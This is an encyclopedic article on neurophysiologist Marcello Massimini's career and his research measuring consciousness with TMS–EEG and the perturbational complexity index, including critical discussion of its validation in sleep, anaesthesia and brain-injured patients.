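# Marcello Massimini: his career and his research on measuring consciousness

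## Training in Milan, Quebec and Madison, 1990–2005

Marcello Massimini (born 5 April 1970 in Milan) is an Italian physician and neurophysiologist, and professor of human physiology at the University of Milan. He studies what changes in the brain when consciousness fades and returns in sleep, under anaesthesia and after severe brain injury. He is best known for a way of measuring consciousness that needs no cooperation from the person. A magnetic pulse stimulates a small patch of the brain, electrodes on the scalp record how the activity spreads, and the perturbational complexity index measures how complex the response is.

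The practical problem behind this work is that doctors judge whether a brain-injured patient is conscious by what the patient does, such as following a target with the eyes or moving a hand on request. Moving a hand on request requires hearing the words, understanding them, deciding to comply and having muscles that still work. An injury can remove any of these abilities without removing consciousness. In locked-in syndrome, for example, paralysis leaves an aware person with almost no means of showing it. In his lecture *Complessità e coscienza* ("Complexity and consciousness"), Massimini gives the everyday example of dreaming, in which the brain produces vivid experience almost every night while the sleeper responds to nothing.

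In the slides of another lecture, *Alla ricerca della coscienza* ("In search of consciousness"), Massimini gives an error rate of 40 per cent in telling apart vegetative patients, who open their eyes but show no sign of awareness, and minimally conscious patients, who show slight and inconsistent signs. He counts 50,000 unresponsive and 300,000 minimally responsive patients in the United States. Such counts are rough. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in Scientific American's *New Technique Seeks to Measure Consciousness*, puts the number of Americans in a lasting vegetative state at no more than 25,000.

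### The brain on the table

Massimini studied medicine at Milan from 1990 to 1996. In *Complessità e coscienza* he describes a medical student's first autopsy, an experience he says he had himself. The pathologist passes the brain around, and each student holds a kilo and a half of matter that, hours before, contained a world as large as their own. The scene raises the question of what the brain has that the liver and the heart lack. Electrical signals cannot be the answer, since the heart produces them too. The number of neurons cannot be the answer either, because the cerebellum has about 80 billion by Massimini's figures and yet seems to contribute nothing to consciousness. His slides include the case of a person who lived without a cerebellum.

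The thalamocortical system has only about 20 billion neurons. It consists of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and the thalamus, a structure deep inside that exchanges signals with the cortex. Consciousness seems to depend on this system, but activity in the system doesn't seem to be enough. During non-REM sleep, which includes the deep sleep of the early night, cortical neurons fire at average rates close to those of quiet wakefulness, yet people often report no experience when woken from it. In REM sleep, when vivid dreams are most common, experience returns although the sleeper remains cut off from the world.

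All of Massimini's later work on this puzzle used two techniques, electroencephalography (EEG) and transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). EEG records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next but locates them imprecisely, because every electrode picks up the summed activity of a great many neurons. "High-density" EEG, which uses dozens to hundreds of electrodes, locates them more precisely. TMS stimulates the brain with a magnetic pulse from a coil on the scalp. The pulse lasts about a millisecond and reaches one to two tesla, according to *Eyes Open on Sleep and Wake*. The rapidly changing field induces a current in the tissue below, which makes neurons in a small patch of cortex fire.

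In deep non-REM sleep, the EEG shows slow waves, which are large voltage swings that occur about once a second. During these waves, cortical neurons are depolarised for part of a second, meaning that their membrane voltage is close to the firing threshold, and they fire intensively. Then they become hyperpolarised, further from the threshold, and fall silent. Physiologists call the silence an OFF-period and the whole cycle the slow oscillation.

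### Calcium and glia at Laval

Mircea Steriade, who discovered the slow oscillation, was Massimini's first mentor abroad. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Steriade recalls giving up clinical neurology in Bucharest to be free to do experiments, and leaving Romania in May 1968 on a passport valid for three months. He became a professor at Laval University in Quebec that year and spent the rest of his career studying the rhythms that the cortex and thalamus generate.

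The exact dates of Massimini's work at Laval are unclear. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2018) lists him as an assistant scientist there in 1999–2000, but his CV of April 2022 lists him as a doctoral student there in 2000–2001. The earlier dates fit slightly better, because he received his doctorate in physiology from Milan in February 2001 and the first paper from Laval came out the following month.

At Laval, Massimini worked with Florin Amzica, a collaborator of Steriade's, on why cortical neurons fall silent together. This is puzzling because each neuron receives a barrage of input from its neighbours during the active phase, which might be expected to keep the activity going. The two men recorded from inside cortical cells and measured the fluid around them. According to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research's profile *Marcello Massimini*, he studied these oscillations between activity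 and silence under anaesthesia, which produces a rhythm much like that of deep sleep.

Massimini and Amzica (2001), in *Extracellular calcium fluctuations and intracellular potentials in the cortex*, measured a fall of about 20 per cent in the calcium concentration outside the cells over the course of each active phase. When an impulse reaches the end of a nerve fibre, calcium flows in from outside and triggers the release of a chemical transmitter onto the next cell. Release depends steeply on calcium, and they estimated by calculation that a 20 per cent loss halves its probability, which corresponds roughly to a cubic relation (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). As the neurons fire, they use up the calcium, their connections weaken, and each cell loses the input that kept it near threshold. Neighbouring cells share the same fluid, which helps to explain why they stop together. The silence then lasts 200 to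 600 milliseconds.

In a second paper, *Glial and neuronal interactions during slow wave and paroxysmal activities* (2002), Amzica and Massimini studied glia, the non-neuronal cells that fill much of the brain and regulate the ions around neurons. They recorded simultaneously from a neuron and a glial cell one or two millimetres apart. The active phase began in the neuron, and the glial cell followed 88 milliseconds later. At the start of the silent phase, the glial cell led and the neuron followed 79 milliseconds later, so glia do not merely mirror neurons. Signals passed efficiently through the cortical network only during the first 30 per cent of the neuron's active phase, as would be expected if the connections were weakening. In epileptic seizures, the lag at onset shrank to 1.8 milliseconds.

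Neither paper settled why the cortex goes silent. The cells that change first need not cause what follows, and there are other possible mechanisms. Four years later, Massimini and his colleagues in Madison attributed the switch to potassium currents, which build up inside active neurons and eventually pull them away from threshold. The two explanations are compatible. The role of the thalamus is also disputed. Steriade held that the cortex generates the slow oscillation by itself, but Crunelli, Errington and colleagues (2011), in *The thalamic low-threshold Ca2+ potential*, argue that its full expression in an intact brain requires both the cortex and the thalamus.

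### Slow waves that travel

After a postdoctoral year in Milan, Massimini joined Giulio Tononi's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2002, with a Pickwick fellowship from the US National Sleep Foundation. Tononi, an Italian psychiatrist and neuroscientist who trained in Pisa, had spent the 1990s at the Neurosciences Institute, first in New York and then in San Diego, according to his page at the Cirelli-Tononi Lab. In Madison, Massimini could observe the slow oscillation across a whole human head, after studying it in one or two cells at a time at Laval.

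For a study published in 2004, he and Tononi's group used a net of 256 electrodes to record eight men aged 20 to 25 during the first hour or so of the night. CIFAR describes these as the first high-density EEG recordings of sleeping humans. A computer program identified slow waves as negative swings that lasted 0.3 to 1 second, went deeper than 80 microvolts, and were followed by a rise of more than 140 microvolts. It found about 320 waves per sleeper, none in wakefulness or REM sleep. The rate rose from 1.5 a minute in the lightest stage of sleep to 21 in the deepest.

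For every wave, the team then noted when the voltage reached its lowest point at each electrode. The electrode that reached it first marked the wave's origin, and the delays at the others formed a map. In about 80 per cent of the waves, the delays grew smoothly with distance from the origin, which showed that the wave was travelling. The delays would have been about equal if the whole cortex had switched at once, and scattered if different regions had switched independently.

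The waves travelled at 1.2 to 7 metres per second, with an average of 2.7, measured along a row of 20 electrodes from the forehead to the back of the head. They could start almost anywhere and go in any direction, and successive waves often started far apart. Still, just over half began at the front of the head, and the prevailing direction was from front to back. The pattern differed less between two nights of the same sleeper, a week apart, than between sleepers. Most waves reached only a minority of the electrodes, so even in deep sleep the cortex does not oscillate in unison.

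The speeds deserve some caution because only about 55 per cent of the waves fitted a constant speed along the midline, and a wave that crosses the row at an angle seems faster than it is. The main description has held up, however. *Functional Structure of Spontaneous Sleep Slow Oscillation Activity in Humans* reports about 400 such waves per sleeper in ten other men in their twenties and confirms earlier findings.

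### The theory and the prediction

Also in 2004, Tononi published integrated information theory (IIT), which holds that a physical system is conscious to the degree that its causal structure is both unified and differentiated. Massimini explains the idea with a photodiode, a component that registers only light or dark. It has two possible states, so its state carries log₂(2) = 1 bit of information. A camera sensor with a billion photodiodes has 2^1,000,000,000 possible states, and so carries a billion bits. The sensor is highly differentiated but not unified, because each photodiode works alone and cutting the sensor into pieces would not change what any of them does. Under IIT, it is a billion separate one-bit devices. A system whose parts are all connected but always do the same thing is unified but not differentiated.

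The cortex in a waking person seems to avoid both failures, because its regions specialise, for example in colour or movement, but also influence one another. Tononi therefore expected consciousness to depend on effective connectivity, the causal influence of one group of neurons on others. Ordinary EEG is a poor guide to this, because activity in two regions can rise and fall together merely when a third drives both, and such correlations persist or even increase in non-REM sleep. To find out whether one region affects another, an experimenter has to disturb the first and see whether the second responds. If Tononi was right, the disturbance would no longer spread in early non-REM sleep, when consciousness fades.

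### The 2005 experiment

Massimini, Tononi, Fabio Ferrarelli, Reto Huber, Steve Esser and Harpreet Singh tested this in *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (*Science*, 2005). Six people lay on a reclining chair with their eyes closed and drifted from wakefulness into non-REM sleep, while a coil delivered a pulse every 2 to 2.3 seconds and a 60-channel EEG recorded the response. The researchers used brain scans to aim the coil at the front part of the right premotor cortex, which is involved in planning movement. This area has many long connections, and stimulating it does not make the scalp muscles twitch and spoil the recording. They kept the pulse at 90 per cent of the strength needed to move a muscle.

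A TMS coil clicks and taps the scalp. Both sensations evoke brain responses that also change with sleep, so an experimenter could mistake a fading response to the click for a fading response to the pulse. The team took care to reduce the sound and the touch, and the participants reported that they were not aware of the pulses, although Koch, writing about the method in general, mentions a slight sting. The first response also arose under the coil, within about 15 milliseconds, and not in the regions that handle hearing.

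| State | First response under the coil | How long activity lasted | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet wakefulness | Fast waves, 20–35 per second | About 300 milliseconds | Premotor and prefrontal cortex on both sides; in some people motor and parietal cortex |
| Stage 1 (falling asleep) | 50–85% larger than awake | 150–200 milliseconds | The matching area in the other hemisphere, but no prefrontal or parietal areas |
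| Non-REM sleep, stages 2 and 3 | About twice as large as awake | Under 150 milliseconds | Not beyond the stimulated area |

The sleeping cortex reacted more strongly than the waking one but failed to pass the activity on. The stronger reaction rules out the simplest explanation, that sleeping neurons are just harder to excite. All six participants showed the same contrast, and it also appeared in the two in whom the team could stimulate the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head. In Scientific American, Koch compares the waking cortex to a well-cast church bell that rings on after the clapper strikes, and the sleeping cortex to a stunted, badly tuned one.

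Tononi concluded in the university's news release, *Deep sleep short-circuits brain's grid of connectivity* (2005), that when consciousness fades, "the brain breaks down into little islands that can't talk to one another." The result counts in favour of IIT, which had predicted that one particular property would collapse in non-REM sleep while firing and synchrony continued. But any theory on which consciousness requires distant regions to exchange signals makes the same prediction, and these theories include several of IIT's rivals. The experiment also did not measure integrated information, the quantity that sets IIT apart. It showed that a precondition for integration fails, and the dispute over the theory has continued.

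To explain why the activity stops, Massimini and his colleagues pointed first to the slow oscillation. In non-REM sleep, cortical neurons tend to fall silent after any burst of activity. The pulse excites them strongly, which would tip them into this silence, called an OFF-period, and stop the activity from spreading. If so, the connections are intact, but the cells fall silent just when they would have passed the signal on. (Massimini later found the same kind of silence in awake patients with brain injuries.) They also allowed that the thalamus might block the signal, or that the balance between excitation and inhibition in the cortex might shift. The scalp recordings could not show which explanation was right. Esser, Hill and Tononi (2009) later studied the question with a large-scale computer model in *Breakdown of effective connectivity during slow wave sleep*.

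A more serious worry is that the breakdown might reflect sleep itself and have little to do with consciousness. Falling asleep changes many things, including the supply of chemicals that keep the cortex alert. The 2005 paper also relied on other people's awakening studies for the link between early non-REM sleep and absent experience. REM sleep can help separate sleep from loss of consciousness because the sleeper is usually dreaming, and Massimini and his colleagues named it as the next test. According to the summary in *Global field synchronization reveals rapid eye movement sleep as most synchronized*, the response in REM sleep spread further and lasted longer than in early non-REM sleep, but stayed more local than in wakefulness. This is hard to reconcile with the view that sleep alone stops the response from spreading, but it doesn't match consciousness neatly either if dreams are as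 vivid as waking life.

The paper ended with a proposal to use the same method to study anaesthesia and neurological and psychiatric conditions that impair consciousness. When it appeared on 30 September 2005, Massimini was already partly based in Italy again. The news release describes him as a research associate at Wisconsin, while the paper lists addresses in both Madison and Milan. This overlap may explain why his 2018 CV dates his time at Wisconsin to 2002–2006, while his 2022 CV has it ending in 2005.

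## A laboratory in Milan and an index of consciousness, 2006–2016

After his years in Madison, Massimini built a TMS–EEG laboratory in the University of Milan's department at the Luigi Sacco hospital. The 2005 sleep experiment had compared each of six people awake and then asleep. Doctors usually have no recording from before a patient's injury, so they need a scale that makes results comparable between people. The laboratory published such a scale in 2013 and a larger test of it in 2016.

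### The people and the equipment

Mario Rosanova led the laboratory's first study of brain-injured patients, Simone Sarasso led a comparison of three anaesthetics, and Silvia Casarotto led the 2016 test. Andrea Pigorini worked on recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Adenauer Casali designed the index with Massimini and had moved to São Paulo by the time it appeared.

The patients came mostly through two partners. One was the neurologist Steven Laureys's Coma Science Group in Liège, Belgium, where Massimini was a visiting professor from 2009 to 2012. Laureys's and Massimini's groups ran the patient studies and several anaesthesia experiments together. The other partner was the Don Gnocchi foundation, which runs a rehabilitation hospital in Milan. Massimini sat on its scientific board from 2014 to 2021 and became scientific coordinator of its department for severe brain injury in 2018.

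Recording EEG during a magnetic pulse is difficult. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the pulse can saturate an ordinary amplifier for several seconds, by which time the brain's response is long over. Early TMS-compatible amplifiers avoided this by holding the signal constant for a few milliseconds, while newer ones have enough range to keep recording throughout the pulse. The Milan group used a 60-channel amplifier and a navigation system that tracks the coil against a scan of the person's brain, so that every pulse reaches the same spot. With patients, navigation also keeps the coil away from damaged cortex, which may not respond at all.

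Massimini became associate professor of human physiology at Milan in 2013 and full professor in 2016, the year he also became a fellow of CIFAR's programme on brain, mind and consciousness. His 2022 CV lists a guest professorship in Bern (2015–2017) and two years as coordinator of Milan's doctoral programme in philosophy and human sciences. He received a research award from the European Sleep Research Society in 2006 and two prizes in 2011, one for young investigators in sleep research and one from the Italian psychophysiological society. In 2013 he received a James S. McDonnell Scholar Award, an American grant that helped to pay for the 2016 study. He won the Lombard Institute's Faustino Savoldi gold medal and the Athena Award in 2017. In 2021 the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, gave him an innovation award.

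### From a picture to a number

In a 2010 study led by Fabio Ferrarelli, six healthy volunteers in Wisconsin received the sedative midazolam until they stopped responding to gentle shaking. Effective connectivity broke down, much as it had in the earlier sleep experiments. In 2012 Rosanova, Massimini and the Liège group applied the method to patients who had come out of a coma, and found that connectivity returned as patients in a vegetative state regained consciousness.

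These studies described the response, and a description is hard to turn into a scale. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, calls the earlier measures qualitative and insensitive to degrees of consciousness. A strong enough pulse in non-REM sleep sets off a slow wave that covers much of the cortex, so a dreamless sleeper could score as high as someone awake on a measure of how far the activity spreads. But in the sleeper many regions switch on together and stay on for a few hundred milliseconds, whereas in the waking brain they become active at different times and in different ways.

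Casali suggested borrowing a method from file compression. A compression program shortens a file by finding repetitions in it, so the compressed size indicates how much non-redundant information the file holds. A response confined to one patch of cortex compresses to a small size because there is little to describe. A response in which every region does the same thing also compresses well, because it is repetitive. Only a response that is both widespread and varied stays large when compressed. Tononi's theory associates consciousness with these two properties, which it calls integration and differentiation.

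The perturbational complexity index (PCI) puts this into practice in six steps:

1. The coil delivers a long series of pulses, typically 150 to 250, to one spot. Averaging the EEG that follows each pulse cancels activity unrelated to it.
2. A computer model of the head estimates which currents in the cortex produced the voltages on the scalp. Each point for which it estimates a current is a "source".
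3. A statistical test separates currents that the pulse evoked from chance fluctuations.
4. The results go into a matrix with one row for each source and one column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds. An entry is 1 if the source was significantly active at that moment and 0 if it was not.
5. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm, published in 1976, reads the matrix as one long string and counts the different patterns needed to describe it. This count is c.
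6. A formula adjusts c for the length of the string and the proportion of ones:

PCI = c · log₂(L) / (L · H)

Here L is the number of entries in the matrix and H is their entropy, a measure of how evenly they divide into ones and zeros. If p is the fraction of ones, H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). A long random string with the same L and p has about L·H/log₂(L) patterns, and PCI is the actual number of patterns divided by this number. Without the adjustment, a response could score higher just by being larger.

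Two strings of 16 digits, each with six ones and ten zeros, show how the counting works. The algorithm reads each string from the left and ends a part as soon as its digits form a sequence that has not occurred before. Any digits left at the end also count as a part.

| String | Parts | c | c · log₂(L) / (L · H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001101001000101 | 0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101 | 6 | 1.57 |
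| 0000000000111111 | 0 · 0000000001 · 11111 | 3 | 0.79 |

For both strings, p = 6/16 and H ≈ 0.954, so L·H ≈ 15.3 and log₂(L) = 4. The first string scores twice as high as the second only because its ones are arranged less predictably. The absolute scores mean little, because the comparison with randomness holds only for very long strings. These have 16 entries, while a real matrix has a hundred thousand or more. As a result, even the second, more regular string scores higher than any waking brain in the 2013 study.

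When the pulse evokes almost no response, H is close to zero, and dividing by it could turn a few stray ones into a large score. The laboratory's later procedure therefore sets PCI to zero whenever H is 0.08 or less. H is 0.08 when about 1 per cent of the entries are ones, roughly the proportion that the statistical test would produce by chance.

### The results of 2013

Casali and his co-authors calculated PCI for 208 recording sessions from 52 people. They took some of the data from the earlier sleep, midazolam and patient studies and recorded the rest for this study.

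| Group | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Healthy, midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Healthy, xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Healthy, propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Healthy, lighter propofol sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
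| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

In healthy people, the lowest waking value was well above the highest value during unconsciousness. Stimulating a different one of the five cortical areas or changing the strength of the pulse made no significant difference, provided that the pulse evoked a response. In one volunteer, the same pulse gave a score of 0.51 in wakefulness and 0.21 in non-REM sleep. A much stronger pulse, which activated most of the sleeping cortex, raised the score only to 0.23.

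The gap was far narrower among the patients. Vegetative patients scored as high as 0.31, and minimally conscious patients as low as 0.32. Casali and his co-authors acknowledged that 20 patients were too few to show that the groups never overlap. They had even less evidence on dreaming, with a usable REM recording from only one sleeper, who scored 0.46 and reported a dream on waking.

### Ketamine, and people who cannot respond but are conscious

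All the healthy volunteers under deep anaesthesia in 2013 were both unresponsive and unconscious, so PCI might have been tracking either one. Sarasso's 2015 study separated the two with ketamine, an anaesthetic that leaves people unresponsive but often dreaming. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (Breyton, Fousek and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed the data, reports that 15 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 28 received propofol, xenon or ketamine, five to each drug, and all became completely unresponsive. On waking, the propofol and xenon groups reported no experience, while the ketamine group described vivid dreams. PCI fell to 0.31 or below with propofol and xenon but stayed above 0.31 with ketamine.

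This is the best evidence that PCI tracks experience rather than the ability to respond, but it depends on what volunteers remember. Someone who had experiences under propofol and forgot them would count as unconscious, and nobody can be sure that a volunteer on ketamine was dreaming at the moment of the pulse.

### The claim of 100 per cent accuracy

In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) then assembled a benchmark of 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could all say whether they had been conscious. The benchmark held 540 recordings from wakefulness, dreaming, deep sleep and anaesthesia, according to *Dissociations between spontaneous electroencephalographic features and the perturbational complexity index* (Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, 2024). A cut-off of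 0.31 on the index separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error.

The team had chosen that cut-off from the same benchmark, using receiver operating characteristic analysis, a standard method that tries every possible threshold and finds the one that best separates two groups. The 100 per cent therefore means that the two groups did not overlap in this sample. That is striking for a brain measure, but it doesn't show how often a fixed cut-off would misclassify new people. Even if the cut-off had been fixed in advance, zero errors in 150 people would be compatible with a true error rate of about 2 per cent.

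The patients provided a fairer test, since they had played no part in setting the threshold. Of 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 scored above 0.31, or 94.7 per cent. These patients show behavioural signs of awareness, so the two low scores were probably misses. (For each patient the team used the highest value from several stimulation sites, which reduces the risk of missing consciousness because one site happens to respond poorly.)

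Of 43 patients in a vegetative state, 13 showed no measurable response to the pulse, 21 had low scores, and nine scored above 0.31. Either those nine were conscious and repeated bedside examinations had missed it, or they were unconscious and their PCI scores were false positives. Researchers can't use the benchmark to tell which is true, because none of the unconscious people in it had a severe brain injury.

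Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) report in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* that the outcome was known for eight of the nine patients, and that six of those eight later became minimally conscious. This makes it hard to dismiss their scores as noise. But a patient who shows awareness months later may not have been aware on the day of the test, and PCI might instead detect whether a brain is healthy enough to recover.

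A second test that detects consciousness in another way would provide better confirmation. In 2013, Casali and his co-authors proposed trying PCI on vegetative patients whose brain activity changes consistently when someone gives them verbal instructions. A patient who passed both tests would strengthen the case for PCI. Failing the instruction test would be only weak evidence that a patient is unconscious, as is failing to follow a request at the bedside. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit*, a later case report, describes one critically ill patient whose TMS–EEG response suggested consciousness although other assessments pointed to a vegetative state.

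### The Moscow replication

Sinitsyn and his colleagues at the Research Center of Neurology in Moscow applied the Milan procedure, with the same cut-off of 0.31, to 24 new patients. Eleven of the 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cut-off, and the other scored 0.27. Four of the 11 unresponsive patients also scored above it. The unresponsive patients' scores fell into two clusters, from 0.20 to 0.26 and from 0.45 to 0.56, so moving the cut-off slightly would not have reclassified any of them.

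The patients were new, but the team was not wholly independent. Casarotto was one of the two people who analysed the TMS–EEG data, and Angela Comanducci of Don Gnocchi, who had also worked on the 2016 study, rated the ordinary EEG. Both worked without knowing the patients' diagnoses, which reduced the risk of bias in reading the recordings but did not protect against any weakness in the shared method. The sample was also small. Eleven out of 12 is 92 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 62 to nearly 100. Half of the patients received stimulation at only one site, which may have lowered some scores.

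Sinitsyn and colleagues knew the outcomes of three high-scoring unresponsive patients. One became minimally conscious and two did not improve. In 2016, six out of eight such patients had improved, but the difference could easily be chance. The team had no outcomes for the seven low scorers, so their data cannot show whether high scorers are more likely to recover.

### Whether EEG alone would do

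TMS–EEG requires costly equipment, trained staff and a patient who can safely undergo magnetic stimulation, but most hospitals already record ordinary EEG. If the brain's spontaneous activity carried the same information, doctors would have little reason to stimulate it.

In 2024, Casarotto, Massimini and colleagues compared PCI with resting EEG in 39 minimally conscious patients. Healthy people at rest show strong alpha waves, at 8 to 13 cycles per second, and little delta activity, which is below 4 cycles per second. The patients' EEG was mildly abnormal in 10 cases, moderately abnormal in 22 and severely abnormal in seven. All seven patients with severe abnormalities, and about half of those with moderate ones, had more delta and less alpha than any of the healthy volunteers, a pattern more typical of the vegetative state. PCI was above 0.31 in all 39 patients, regardless of their EEG.

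The comparison is weaker evidence for PCI than it seems. Every patient in it was conscious by behavioural criteria, so it tested only whether each method misses consciousness, and a device that always gave a high reading would also have scored 39 out of 39. Of the 40 patients originally enrolled, 28 had already taken part in the 2016 study. Casarotto and her colleagues also note that they examined only a few of the many features researchers extract from spontaneous EEG. PCI's uses are further limited because, among these patients, scores above the cut-off were unrelated to how much awareness the patients showed in their behaviour.

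Breyton and his colleagues, again including Massimini, tried a more elaborate analysis in 2025. They started with a computer model of 84 connected brain regions and varied the strength of the connections. The model's response to a simulated pulse was most complex when the connections were of intermediate strength. At about the same strength, its spontaneous activity was most "fluid", meaning that the pattern of correlations between regions kept changing and returning to earlier forms. This suggested that fluidity at rest might be used in place of PCI.

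To test the idea, Breyton and colleagues reanalysed the resting EEG of the volunteers in the 2015 study. They measured the correlations between all 1,770 pairs of electrodes in short, successive windows and calculated how much the similarity between windows varied. This measure, fluidity, separated propofol and xenon anaesthesia from wakefulness and ketamine perfectly, as PCI had done. Another resting measure, the number of different activity patterns in a recording, distinguished ketamine from wakefulness in each volunteer, which PCI cannot do.

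The result comes from 15 young, healthy people and four measures tried on the same recordings, so it needs repeating with a threshold fixed beforehand. It also leaves out people with severe brain injuries, for whom the choice of method matters most. In the 2024 study, resting EEG was misleading mainly in these patients, and Breyton and his colleagues have not yet shown that fluidity does better in them.

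## Sleep-like activity in injured brains, 2015–2026

In the 2016 test of PCI, about half of the vegetative patients responded to the pulse but had low scores. The low scores are puzzling because many such patients still have large areas of intact, active cortex. This tissue reacts strongly to a pulse, but the reaction never develops into a complex pattern, much as in healthy people in deep sleep. Massimini's laboratory suspected that parts of an injured brain might be stuck in a state like deep sleep even when the patient's eyes are open. If so, some lost abilities might be recoverable, because sleep, unlike tissue death, is reversible.

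### From a pulse to a silence

The proposed mechanism builds on how Massimini and his colleagues explained the 2005 sleep experiment. In their account, a pulse makes neurons fire, and potassium currents then push them into an OFF-period. During wakefulness, chemicals from the brainstem's activating systems keep these currents weak, so the neurons can keep exchanging signals. In non-REM sleep, the supply of these chemicals drops and the currents strengthen. The more strongly the neurons fire, the deeper the silence that follows tends to be. Physiologists use the term "cortical bistability" for this tendency to fall silent after firing, because the neurons switch between an active and a silent state.

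When the neurons start firing again, the timing seems to depend largely on chance events in the local tissue and no longer on the pulse. This ends the chain of cause and effect that the pulse began, and distant regions cannot build up a lasting interaction. *Bistability breaks-off deterministic responses to intracortical stimulation during non-REM sleep* (Pigorini, Sarasso and colleagues, 2015) describes cortical circuits in this state as responding briefly, then falling silent and losing the effect of the pulse.

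Scalp electrodes cannot detect when individual neurons fall silent, so the laboratory relies on indirect markers. One is a slow wave, below 4 cycles per second, that coincides with a loss of power above 20 cycles per second. Firing neurons produce fast fluctuations in the signal, which fade when the neurons stop firing.

The other marker is the time at which the response stops being locked to the pulse. Suppose the experimenter delivers N pulses and filters out activity below 8 cycles per second. Let φₖ(t) be the phase of the remaining signal, meaning its position in the cycle of peaks and troughs, at time t after pulse number k. The phase-locking factor is

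PLF(t) = |(1/N) · Σₖ exp(i·φₖ(t))|

Each pulse contributes an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of the phase measured after it, and the PLF is the length of the average arrow. It equals 1 if the phase is the same after every pulse. If the phases are random, the arrows nearly cancel, but the PLF is still about 0.06 with 200 pulses and 0.16 with 30. The researchers therefore compare each value with those from before the pulse. They take the last moment when the PLF exceeds chance as the end of the pulse's repeatable effect.

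### Recordings from inside the brain

Pigorini, Massimini and their colleagues tested the mechanism in eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had placed electrodes inside their brains to find the source of the seizures. The team sent 30 electrical pulses through a pair of neighbouring electrode contacts while each patient was awake, and repeated this in the deepest stage of non-REM sleep. They recorded the response at the other contacts, leaving out those in epileptic or visibly abnormal tissue.

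The number of electrode contacts that responded did not differ significantly between sleep and wakefulness. In the 2005 experiment, activity had seemed to stay under the coil during sleep, but the recordings from inside the brain suggest that a signal can still reach other regions, though it has no lasting effect there.

In wakefulness, the response lasted about 500 milliseconds and stayed locked to the pulse throughout. In sleep, a sharp peak at 10 to 50 milliseconds was followed by a large swing in the opposite direction, which peaked at about 200 milliseconds and coincided with a loss of fast activity. The fast activity then returned to waking levels, but it was no longer locked to the pulse and showed no detectable trace of it. In every patient, the contacts that lost fast activity earlier also lost their locking to the pulse earlier.

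The exception was a few contacts next to the stimulating pair, which showed the same silence even in wakefulness, perhaps as a side effect of the current. Their activity still stayed locked for about 500 milliseconds. Pigorini and colleagues suggest that the rest of the waking network fed the locked activity back to them. If so, an isolated silence does little harm, and complexity collapses only when many regions are bistable at once.

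The patients were taking part in a clinical procedure, so the researchers could not wake them to ask about dreams. *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, published in 2016, describes an experiment in which researchers applied TMS towards the back of the cortex shortly before waking people from non-REM sleep and asking about their experience. The response had been larger and the locking shorter when the sleepers said they had not been conscious than when they reported an experience. Because all of them had been in non-REM sleep, the difference is harder to attribute to sleep itself.

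### Vegetative patients with their eyes open

The laboratory looked for the same silence in 16 vegetative patients, all from the low-scoring group of 2016 (Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues, 2018, *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*). It compared them with 20 healthy people, eight of whom it also recorded in deep sleep. The patients lay with their eyes open. The researchers paused to rouse anyone who seemed drowsy, and they aimed the coil only at intact cortex.

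| Average time after the pulse | Healthy, awake | Healthy, deep sleep | Vegetative state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of fast activity begins | Never occurred | 127 ms | 103 ms |
| Locking ends (parietal cortex) | 248 ms | 168 ms | 167 ms |
| PCI stops growing | 272 ms | Not given | 197 ms |

The OFF-period appeared in all 16 patients and at every site the team stimulated, at the front of the brain and further back, even when the EEG just before the pulse showed no slow waves. The neurons may fall silent only when something excites them, which would help to explain why ordinary EEG can miss the problem.

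PCI stopped growing earlier in patients whose silence came earlier (R² = 0.46) and in those whose activity stopped being locked to the pulse earlier (R² = 0.56). The correlation with locking is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because PCI counts only activity that survives averaging over many pulses, and activity no longer locked to the pulse mostly averages away. The correlation with silence is better evidence, although it cannot show that one causes the other. The team had selected patients with a PCI below 0.31, so the findings apply to patients with low scores and not to the vegetative state in general.

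One patient's recovery fits the theory. The patient was in a vegetative state at the first recording, two days after doctors stopped sedation. Over about two weeks, as the patient became minimally conscious and then recovered further, the OFF-period weakened, the locking lasted longer and PCI rose to waking values. Rosanova and colleagues also point to an experiment on isolated slices of cortex, in which drugs that reduce bistability restored both locking and complexity. The slice experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect because the experimenters changed the bistability themselves, but its results may not apply to patients.

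An injury could make intact cortex bistable in several ways. It might cut the fibres that carry activating signals up from the brainstem. It might sever connections between cortical regions, which deprives neurons of excitation and leaves inhibition dominant. Or it might make the thalamus fire in bursts followed by long silences. The recordings could not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Local sleep in conscious people

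If OFF-periods at every site go with unconsciousness, a person with a smaller injury might have them in one area and remain conscious. In *Local sleep-like cortical reactivity in the awake brain after focal injury* (2020), Sarasso and his colleagues examined 30 conscious patients with lasting damage from strokes, bleeding or trauma. Pulses near the damage evoked slow waves and OFF-periods, and the local response was less complex, while pulses to the other hemisphere evoked the complex responses typical of wakefulness. Bistability in one area is therefore compatible with consciousness, though it might impair functions that depend on that area, such as hand movement.

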